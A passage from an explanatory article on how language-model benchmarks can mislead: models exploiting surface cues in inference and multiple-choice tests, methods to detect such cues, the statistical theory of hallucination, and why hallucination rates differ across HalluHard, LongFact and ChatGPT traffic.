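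The same research group later showed that a model's ordinary test score is a poor predictor of its performance on HANS. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times with the same data. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's own test questions, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

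### Whether newer models still use the cues

Larger models have mostly overcome the simplest of these rules. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on HANS pairs, and it got 100% of the misleading word-overlap pairs right. It was weaker on misleading stretches (74%) and clauses (80%), and Google's Gemini-Pro scored below 50% on both. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) point out that developers had by then mostly stopped reporting inference tests when they released a model. They examined 40 of the MNLI pairs that the largest Llama 3.1 model was marked wrong on and found every one at least somewhat ambiguous.

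High scores still leave open how newer models reach their answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by deleting every noun from the sentence pairs. A person can often no longer tell what such a pair means, so a model that still gets it right must be using something else. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

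R = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

With three possible labels, chance is 33.3%, so a model that drops from 90% to 70% keeps 36.7 / 56.7, or 65%, of its advantage over chance. The seven models that answer without reasoning first kept 36% to 70% on MNLI. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) asked people to write hypotheses that would fool strong models, and one-sentence baselines do poorly on it. The same seven models kept only 14% to 29% on that test. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on the two tests (43% and 38%).

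The models might have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely copied. To rule that out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had two other language models write new hypotheses for sentences published after 1 September 2026, some in MNLI's style and some without its best-known cues. All eight models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the cue-free ones (37% to 57%). When the researchers left only nouns and verbs in the text, removing words such as "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of their advantage on the cue-free pairs instead. Memorisation cannot explain this pattern, because the sentences were new. However, the cue-free hypotheses were also longer, and usually only one volunteer had checked each pair.

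The models labelled 93% to 98% of the cue-free pairs correctly when the words were left intact. They can therefore draw the inference without the cue, but they can also exploit the cue when it is present. Either could produce a high MNLI score, so the score is weak evidence of the ability, even for a model that has it.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. As with the one-sentence baselines, these scores show that the options contain cues, but not that models use them when they can read the question.

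Answering correctly without seeing the question can also take real skill. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the options and read a sample of their written reasoning. Some of it relied on crude cues, such as choosing the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled relevant facts or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question and answered correctly on ARC, a school science test, they had guessed the original question 83% of the time. This counts against treating every such success as a flaw in the model. But working out a missing question is not the knowledge of science that a reader would take the score to measure, and written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.

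### Sentence structure as a cue to the subject

A sentence's grammatical structure can also serve as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether models learn to associate this structure with a subject domain and then depend on it to give the right answer. They took pairs of names from Wikipedia, such as Paris and France, and sorted them into domains by how they are related, such as a place and its country or a book and its author. They then assigned each domain one sequence of parts of speech and wrote deliberately vague sentences to fit it, such as one saying that the first name "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second.

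The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 of these examples. They asked the models to complete pairs using either the domain's own structure or another domain's. They also replaced words with synonyms, antonyms, or random words of the same part of speech, and paraphrased the prompts, which changes the structure but keeps the meaning. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first with the domain's own prompts and then with another domain's.

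| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

When sentences kept the wording used in training but took their structure from another domain, scores fell by 41 to 54 points, with the largest drop in the largest model. Substituting antonyms, which changes the meaning, barely lowered scores as long as the structure stayed the same. But the experiment was designed to make structure matter, since each domain had only one structure in training and the sentences were so vague that the model had little besides the structure and the first name to identify which relation to complete. The results therefore show that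 models can learn this shortcut, but provide little evidence of how often they do so in ordinary training.

To look for this shortcut in existing models, Shaib and colleagues used instruction templates from FlanV2, a public training collection. They counted a template as in-domain for an item if the model answered the item correctly with it, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then reworded the templates. On Sentiment140, a task of judging the mood of tweets, accuracy with templates reworded using synonyms fell from 85% in-domain to 48% cross-domain for OLMo 2 7B, from 100% to 44% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 69% to 36% for GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

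The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on FlanV2. Without that confirmation, we can't tell which structures a model had seen with which task, so a drop may have another cause. Of the four models, only OLMo 2 7B is known to have trained on the data. The sorting method also makes a drop more likely, because a template that worked once will tend to work again after a small change of wording, whatever the reason it worked. The samples also seem to be tiny, since GPT-4o-mini's in-domain scores are all multiples of one eighth.

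### Separating the cue from the ability

One of the three main ways evaluators can find out whether a model relies on a suspected cue is to make a minimal edit that changes the right answer but leaves the cue alone. This produces a contrast set. In the refund test, evaluators would take a message from a customer who mentions a receipt and qualifies for a refund, and move the purchase date outside the refund period. The model that looks only for "receipt" gives both versions the same answer, so it gets half the questions right but never a whole pair. The model with 90% accuracy would get about 81% of the pairs right if its errors were independent. HANS applies the same idea to word order. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) describes earlier work that used contrast sets on common-sense questions and found no sign that any of the models tested ranked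 high because of cues in the options.

The opposite edit changes only the cue. The evaluators add a receipt to a message from someone who doesn't qualify, and count how often the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. They don't need to know the right answer, so a company can try this on real requests, provided that the edit doesn't change that answer, which is harder to ensure than it sounds. Yuan and colleagues added phrases such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. They attribute the drop to the negation, but a literal-minded reader might also call such a hypothesis neutral, since the premise doesn't mention colours.

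Balepur and colleagues give a cleaner example. They showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle" without the question, which was what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. The model correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

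The third method is to balance the groups so that the cue no longer predicts the answer. In the refund test, the evaluators would keep 25 questions from each of the four groups. The model that uses only the cue would then score 50%, but the test would shrink from 1,000 questions to 100. Reweighting the full test would change the score in the same way, but the estimate would still depend heavily on 50 questions.

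Balancing can also improve the model itself. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained the last layer of their toxicity classifier on balanced groups. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 92.6% to 91.0%. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, and most of their models then did very well on HANS. But when they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, BERT was wrong on every passive premise that implies its hypothesis. The added pairs still included many passive premises that don't imply their hypothesis, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, that a passive premise never implies its hypothesis.

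Removing the questions that contain a cue can cause the same problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would make the word a sign that the answer is not contradiction. Chandak and colleagues found that cleaning had failed in GoldenSwag, a corrected version of the common-sense test HellaSwag. Its makers had selected questions that were harder for models to answer from the options alone, yet a model trained to answer that way scored 93%, compared with 87% on the original.

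### Finding cues that nobody suspected

All three methods require someone to suspect the cue first. Balancing a test against every cue one can think of is also impractical, because ten yes-or-no cues and two possible answers make 2^11 = 2,048 groups, more than the refund test has questions. A one-sentence baseline can reveal cues that nobody has named, but only within the sentence it is given. It cannot find the word-overlap rule, for example, because that rule compares two sentences. *BenchMarker* (2026) automates this kind of check for multiple-choice tests. It has three language models vote on the answer from the options alone and then guess the question, to separate crude cues from cleverer inference.

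Another approach is to start from a model's mistakes. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Such a model might say that it is raining because someone holds an umbrella, even though the sun is visible. The researchers collected 11,225 errors that GPT-4o had made on 55,911 questions from existing tests. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of them to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. For each of these, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models scored at least 30 percentage points lower with the cue than without it.

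On the 124 original images, the 15 models tested scored between 15% and 38%, below the 41% expected from random guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose only images that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that was not used to select the images, are better evidence. It answered correctly on 50% of the generated images containing the cue, compared with 85% of ordinary test images. The 124 patterns account for only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the process could not find cues that GPT-4o failed to recognise or cues that had helped it answer correctly.

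UNMASK starts from the training data instead. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier gives that label unusually often to texts that contain the pattern but for which the label is wrong. For the patterns that pass, a language model edits the text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checks the edit. UNMASK then measures how much the classifier's confidence in the label falls.

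On MNLI, UNMASK found the negation and word-overlap cues without having them specified in advance. BERT used nine of the ten patterns UNMASK selected, and RoBERTa, a stronger model, used six. Neither model used a pattern that multiplied the odds of one label tenfold, in which "always" or "every" appears in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned a shortcut.

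Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a control on film reviews, where words of praise predict a positive label because they express the opinion the task asks about. The program found that BERT depended on none of the 13 word patterns with enough examples to test. But the method can only find cues that fit into a short piece of code, so it misses others, such as a topic or a writing style. It also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured effect of any one of them may be too large. And the researchers checked for reliance only in BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current assistants.

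### When a shortcut is harmless

One can object that a correlation is a problem only if it stops holding. If the receipt cue will always match the right answer in 95% of customers' requests, the model that reads only the cue is more accurate than the one that applies the policy, and the test ranked them correctly. In this example, the objection holds as long as the cue matches the right answer in more than 90% of real requests.

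SpuriVerse offers some support. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on generated images with misleading cues. Its accuracy on original images with cues it had not trained on rose from 35% to 78%, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81% to 67%. The researchers suggest that models depend on shortcuts for part of their ordinary performance. The training may instead have taught the model to avoid the obvious answer, which was always wrong in the generated images. When ordinary images were mixed into the training data, accuracy was 65% on the images with new cues and 74% on ordinary images. The toxicity classifier lost much less overall accuracy, 1.6 points, and gained almost 13 points in its worst group.

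Higher accuracy also doesn't guarantee less harm. In 1,000 requests like those on the test, the cue reader makes 50 errors, all on the exceptions. The model that applies the policy makes 100, about five of them on the exceptions. If an error on an exception does k times as much harm as any other error, the totals are 50k and 95 + 5k, so the cue reader does more harm when k is above about 2.1. The cue reader also fails the same kinds of customer every time, so asking again doesn't help someone with an unusual but valid claim.

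A company that wants to rely on the cue would have to keep checking that it holds. If the cue matched the correct answer in 95% of a random sample of 400 recent requests, the margin of error would be about 2 points, small enough to show that the true rate was still above 90%. But the company would need to know what the cue is, and if it has only the test score, it doesn't know that there is one.

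## Why the hallucination rate depends on which questions are asked

The same model can get about 1% of its claims wrong on one test and well over half on another. Part of the difference comes from how each test counts errors, but much of it comes from the questions. Language models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because their training text names it many times. They do much worse on facts that few documents mention. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong answer.

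### Why true training text still produces false statements

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will still make errors even if everything in that text is true.

Their proof links two tasks. One is generating a statement, which is what a language model does. The other is judging whether a given statement is true. In the judging task, half of the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible false ones. The researchers turn any language model into a judge with a simple rule. If |E| is the number of plausible false statements, a statement counts as true when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as false otherwise. Theorem 1 then says:

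err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's generated statements that are false, and err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of statements it misclassifies in the half-and-half mixture. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and invalid statements, so |V| / |E| is small when there are many more invalid statements than valid ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of true text that does.

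Suppose the plausible statements are all the claims that one of 1,000 people was born on one of 365 days. Then 1,000 statements are true, 364,000 are false, and the threshold is 1/364,000. The source of the training text mentions everyone equally often, but the training sample includes only 800 of the people. The model has learned their birthdays and gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. It has no information about the other 200 birthdays, so it treats all dates as equally likely and gives each statement about those people a probability of 1/365,000.

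When used as a classifier, this model labels every statement about those 200 people false, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 true statements make up a fifth of the true half of the mixture, so err_iiv is 10%. The ratio |V| / |E| is about 0.3%, and δ is zero because 80% of both the model's output and the true text lies above the threshold. The theorem therefore guarantees that at least 19.7% of the statements the model generates are false. The actual rate is 19.9%, because the model guesses a fifth of the time and each guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

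The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgement separately. When the model judges a false statement to be true, it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's share of the mixture. Errors of this kind are therefore at least twice as common in the model's output as in the judging task. When the model judges true statements to be false, it gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they make up at most |V| / |E| of its output. But a calibrated model has to produce low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the true text, so the rest of its low-probability output must be false statements.

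Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If δ were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a common factor would improve the model's predictions, and training is designed to find such improvements. But calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. A model that gave all 365,000 statements the same probability would satisfy it perfectly and still be wrong 364 times in 365.

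A second theorem extends the result to models that answer prompts. It has the same form, but replaces |V| / |E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones.

### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 becomes useful when we know something about how hard the judging task is. A model can learn to judge the spelling of words it has rarely seen because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never read because birthdays don't. Theorem 3 covers arbitrary facts like birthdays. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Each of the N training examples pairs a question with either its correct answer or an abstention.

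A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in those N examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any method of training on the data gives a model for which

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, or 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in which examples the training data happened to include, and shrinks as the data grows.

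The singleton rate matters because an estimator devised by Alan Turing uses it to approximate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 200 out of 1,000 mentions of birthdays are about people mentioned only once, the chance that the next mention is about someone new is roughly 20%. A model can memorise the singletons themselves. The errors that the theorem predicts come from questions whose answers the model has never seen, and the singleton rate indicates how common such questions are.

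Kalai and colleagues give an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, so a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This figure leaves out the theorem's smaller terms. When they are included, the guaranteed minimum for a perfectly calibrated model is 18.0% with 100 million training examples and 7.7% with a million, and there is no guaranteed minimum with 10,000. For large amounts of data, however, the minimum is close to what can be achieved. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method can train a calibrated model with an error rate only slightly above the share of facts that appear exactly once, or about 20.1% with 100 million examples.

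The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose that 100 mentions of birthdays include 80 of one celebrity and one each of 20 private citizens. The singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The theorem's minimum error rate assumes that users ask about these people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when it doesn't hold. If users ask mainly about people the model has never read about, it will nearly always be wrong when it answers. Error rates may also be lower, because the model will hardly ever be wrong if users ask only about the celebrity.

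Rarity doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues point out that books and articles usually appear in several places, such as journals' reference lists and their authors' web pages, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. A model may also represent its input in an unsuitable form. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, which makes it hard for them to count letters. An older type of model predicted each word from only the previous two, so it could not use the start of a sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If half the sentences start with "She" and half with "He", such a model is wrong at least half the time, however many examples of both it was trained on.

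### What later training and search change

The theorems describe a model straight after pretraining. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and avoid errors, and the theorems set no minimum for its error rate after that. In the birthday example, developers might teach the model to say "I don't know" about the 200 people it has never read about, and it would then make no errors. All of its output would lie above the threshold, compared with 80% of the true text, so δ would rise to 20 percentage points and the guaranteed minimum would fall to zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this sense.

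Adding abstentions to the pretraining data would not have the same effect. Theorem 3 already allows for them, and a model that imitates such data learns how often its sources abstain rather than when it lacks the answer itself. Later training is more likely to correct this if developers reward abstention, but the usual tests don't reward it.

With web search, a model can answer a question correctly without having learned the fact, as long as the fact is online and the model finds it and reads it correctly. But some facts, such as some people's birthdays, are not published anywhere, and models sometimes miss or misread facts that are online.

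The theorems give a reason to expect a modern assistant's errors to concentrate on poorly documented facts, but they don't predict how many errors it will make. Kalai and colleagues cite later experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. For fully trained assistants, the evidence has to come from tests.

### Tests built from familiar topics

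Test makers need reference answers they can check, and the easiest facts to check are those that many documents mention. This biases tests towards questions that models are most likely to answer correctly. A model that is wrong about 1% of well-documented facts and 40% of obscure ones would have an error rate of 1.8% on a test where 2% of the questions are about obscure facts. For users who ask about obscure facts 20% of the time, its error rate would be 8.8%.

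LongFact, a popular test of long answers, is open to this bias. It has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics (LLM Stats, *LongFact Objects*). According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a language model wrote the questions, which ask for detailed responses about either broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. A language model is unlikely to think of people and places that hardly appear in its training data. FActScore, a similar test, asks for biographies of notable people, who are generally notable because others have written about them.

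Open-ended questions also let the model select which facts to state. When asked for a biography, it can omit the person's birthday if it can't recall the date, and describe a career it can recall instead. A short question about the birthday only lets it answer or abstain.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, fit this account. In *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, a chart from the same OpenAI report, 1.1% of the model's claims were false for LongFact's concepts, 1.4% for its objects and 3.7% for FActScore's biographies when the model could not search the web. OpenAI graded all three the same way, so the difference between concepts and biographies comes mostly from the questions. OpenAI also reports that, without search, the model gave wrong answers to 40% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That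 figure counts answers rather than claims, so it can't be compared precisely with the 3.7%, but a buyer who had seen only the LongFact figures would not have expected it.

### How many questions it takes to find a rare error

A random sample of real requests can also miss errors if the sample is small or the errors are rare. Suppose the company samples 300 of its customers' requests and finds no false answers. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, the company can rule out error rates of 1% or more, but not lower ones. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 false answers for every million requests the company handles in a month.

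In general, if n items contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. To rule out an error rate of 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 items without an error.

A rare type of request may not appear in the sample. If it makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of containing none. When the type does appear, there are usually only one or two examples, too few to estimate how often the model gets it wrong. If the model is wrong half the time, the type adds only 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate, and there is a 61% chance that the sample contains no error from it. At a million requests a month, customers would still receive 500 wrong answers of this type each month.

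A company that knows about the rare type of request can deliberately collect examples, perhaps 200, then test them separately and reweight the result. Finding that many by random sampling alone would take about 200,000 requests. If nobody knows that the type exists, random sampling or customers' complaints may be the only way to find it.

### HalluHard, a test of difficult questions

HalluHard, a benchmark released in February 2026, concentrates on questions that easier tests tend to leave out. It has 950 opening questions in four domains: legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. The instructions require the model to cite a source next to each factual claim.

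The benchmark's makers randomly select up to five cited claims from each answer. An automatic grader, which makes errors of its own, then searches the web for the sources and tries to read them in full, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. Admitting uncertainty doesn't count as a hallucination. Selecting a fixed number of claims keeps a model from improving its score by writing short answers with few claims.

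Coding needs a different method because an answer can define its own functions, and searching for one of these would wrongly suggest that it doesn't exist. The grader reads the whole response and flags it if any installation step, import or function call is made up. HalluHard's overall average therefore mixes the share of claims flagged in three domains with the share of responses flagged in coding.

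To save money, the makers used 100 opening questions from each of the first three domains and all 200 in coding. The table shows results for some of the 17 configurations they tested.

| Model | Average | Coding | Medical guidelines | Research questions | Legal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 95.3% | 96.9% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 41.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% |
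| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% |

Developers have since replaced all these 2025 models, so the figures are a poor guide to the best models available now. The differences between kinds of questions are likely to last longer than the scores. Without search, for example, Opus 4.5 was more than three times as likely to fail on a claim about medical guidelines as on a whole coding response.

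Search cut Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2%, with almost all of the drop coming from research questions and medical guidelines. Its rate on coding questions was slightly higher with search, as was GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on legal cases, but both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Larger models and models that reasoned before answering generally did better, but more reasoning didn't always help. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The makers point out that more reasoning also led to longer answers with more sources, which gave the model more opportunities to be wrong. Some of the variation may be noise, since the claims at each setting came from only 100 conversations and errors within a conversation tend to occur together.

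### Real sources that don't support the claim

HalluHard reports two kinds of failure separately for research questions. In a reference failure, the cited paper doesn't exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the source doesn't support the claim. Without search, 38.6% of the claims from Opus 4.5 had a reference failure and 83.9% had a content failure. With search, the figures were 7.0% and 29.5%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search reduced reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4%, but content failures only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

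The two categories overlap, since a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that correctly cite a real source but go beyond what it supports. Without search, these made up about 74% of the claims with a correct citation for Opus 4.5 and 66% for GPT-5.2-thinking. With search, the shares fell to 24% and 49%. A user who only checks that the cited paper exists would miss all of these errors.

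The makers suspect that this happens because titles are repeated all over the internet, whereas the details of a paper often appear only in its full text. That fits the argument about singletons better than the invented references do. They also found that the models often couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and so couldn't check the details. Claude cited encyclopedic sources more often, and GPT cited research papers more often. This probably accounts for some of the gap between them, because a general fact in an encyclopedia is easier to get right than a detail in a specialist paper.

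### Later turns and less common programming languages

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation. The makers attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, which remain in the text they read before each new answer. Between about 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared later. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

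However, most incorrect references were not repeated, so repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Follow-up questions may also ask for more specific details. In coding conversations, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn, which suggests that what the user asks for matters more than the length of the conversation. Those conversations usually began with a request to build something and then narrowed to a particular function or bug, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent details.

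In coding, the task can also stay much the same while the amount of documentation changes. Python is far more widely used than Elixir or Scala, so models have more Python to learn from. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python responses, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala. Reasoning reduced the gap, with GPT-5-thinking hallucinating in 34.7% of responses for Python, 48.7% for Elixir and 41.3% for Scala. It did worse than the version without reasoning on Python but better on the other two. A Python-only test of coding assistants would therefore understate the problem for people who use other languages and rank these two models in the wrong order for them.

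### Obscure things and things that don't exist

A separate experiment with HalluHard's models gives the most direct evidence about rare facts. It used 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. Artworks and research papers each had two groups. One covered real but obscure items, such as works by lesser-known artists in local galleries or papers with fewer than 50 citations, and the other covered items invented for the experiment. Both used the same question templates, so the main difference was whether the item existed.

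The models tended to abstain when an item was invented and to answer wrongly when it was real but obscure. The makers suggest that a made-up title leaves no trace in the training data, and that a model can detect this absence and abstain. An obscure work leaves a few traces, enough to make the name look familiar but not to supply the answer, and a guess then has some chance of being right.

This qualifies the simple theory, in which errors come from questions the model has never seen answered. After later training, a model may recognise that it knows nothing about many names and decline to answer questions about them. Its remaining errors then occur mostly on things it knows only partly. A test using fictitious people, places and papers is easy to build, because abstaining is always correct, but it would make models look more careful than they are with real ones.

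With only 50 questions in a group, the margin of error can reach 14 percentage points. The other three groups, on geography, history and science, mixed obscure facts with invented ones, so they can't separate the two explanations. Which facts count as obscure also depends on each model's training data.

### One model, three hallucination rates

Published hallucination rates for GPT-5-thinking range from below 1% to 64.8%. The lowest are in OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which shows that, with web search, 0.7% and 0.8% of claims were false on the two parts of LongFact and 1.0% on FActScore. LLM Stats lists a "score" of 0.008 out of 1 on the objects part of LongFact for GPT-5, the only model evaluated. This matches OpenAI's 0.8%, so it is presumably an error rate, but a reader could easily mistake it for very low accuracy.

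OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports a hallucination rate of 4.5% on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, also with search. This is roughly five times the rate on the public tests. On the same traffic, the older model o3 had a rate of 12.7%, and GPT-4o had 12.9%.

OpenAI's 4.5% is the share of claims that contain a minor or major error. The same chart shows that 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error. The two figures are close by coincidence. The average response had 7.2 correct claims. If OpenAI pooled the claims from all responses, this implies an average of about 7.5 claims per response, 0.34 of them incorrect. As many as 34% of responses could have contained an error, if no response had more than one. Someone who asks how often ChatGPT made a mistake could reasonably be told 4.5%, 4.8% or up to 34%,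 depending on what they meant.

HalluHard's 64.8% differs from OpenAI's figures in almost every respect:

| | LongFact and FActScore | ChatGPT traffic | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0.7% to 1.0% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| Questions | Concepts, objects and notable people | Representative of real conversations | Difficult questions in four domains, each with two follow-ups |
| Web search | On | On | Off |
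| Citations | No stated requirement | No stated requirement | Required |
| Unit | All relevant factual claims | Factual claims | Up to five cited claims per response, or whole responses in coding |
| Error | The claim is false | The claim has a minor or major factual error | The source is missing, wrongly cited or doesn't fully support the claim |
| Grader | o3 with web access | A language model with web access | A program that searches for and reads sources, or GPT-5-mini with search in coding |

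The hallucination rate depends heavily on which claims are graded. OpenAI had o3 list every relevant factual claim in a LongFact or FActScore response, including easy ones that nobody would look up. Except on coding tasks, HalluHard's grader considers only claims that the model attributed to a source. If an answer contains twenty simple, true, uncited statements and two wrong statements with citations, its error rate is 9% by the first method and 100% by the second.

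HalluHard's definition of an error is also stricter. Under its instructions for legal cases, a citation fails if any detail, such as the year or page, is wrong, and a claim fails if its source supports it only in part. A true statement attached to the wrong source therefore counts as a hallucination, though it would pass a test of factual accuracy. The graders also differ, and OpenAI's grader for ChatGPT traffic agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI measured its own model, while outside researchers ran HalluHard months later through the developer API, with the default reasoning effort.

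The lack of search probably explains some of the gap, but not most of it. On HalluHard, search cut the rate by about 30% for GPT-5.2-thinking and by half for Opus 4.5. If GPT-5-thinking had benefited similarly, its rate would have fallen to between 32% and 46%, still at least seven times the rate on ChatGPT traffic. Turning search off in OpenAI's own tests raised the rate only to between 1.1% and 3.7%. We can't tell from these results how much of the remaining gap comes from harder questions and how much from the required citations and stricter grading. To find out, someone would have to run the same model on both sets of questions with one grader and one definition of an error.

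HalluHard is no more representative of ordinary use than LongFact, because its makers chose difficult questions. Most of a shop's customers, for example, don't ask for citations to case law. But a moderate average error rate can hide a small group of requests on which the model is very unreliable. If 95% of a model's claims were of a kind it gets wrong 1% of the time, and the other 5% were of a kind it gets wrong 65% of the time, its overall error rate would be 4.2%, close to the figure for ChatGPT. That 5% would account for more than three quarters of the errors, and a user who mostly asked for such claims would get more wrong claims than right ones.

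## How the scoring rule decides which model looks reliable

The scoring rule can decide which of two models looks more reliable, even if both answer the same questions and the same grader marks them. OpenAI gave an example in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). On SimpleQA, its set of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%.

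The table compares the two on five measures, where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones and n the number of questions.

| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / n | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | i / n | 75% | 26% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions attempted | i / (c + i) | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | i / (n − c) | 99% | 33% |
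| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / n | −51 | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model but does far worse on every other measure. Its error rate is nearly three times as high when calculated over all questions, but 1.4 times as high when calculated over only the questions each model attempted.

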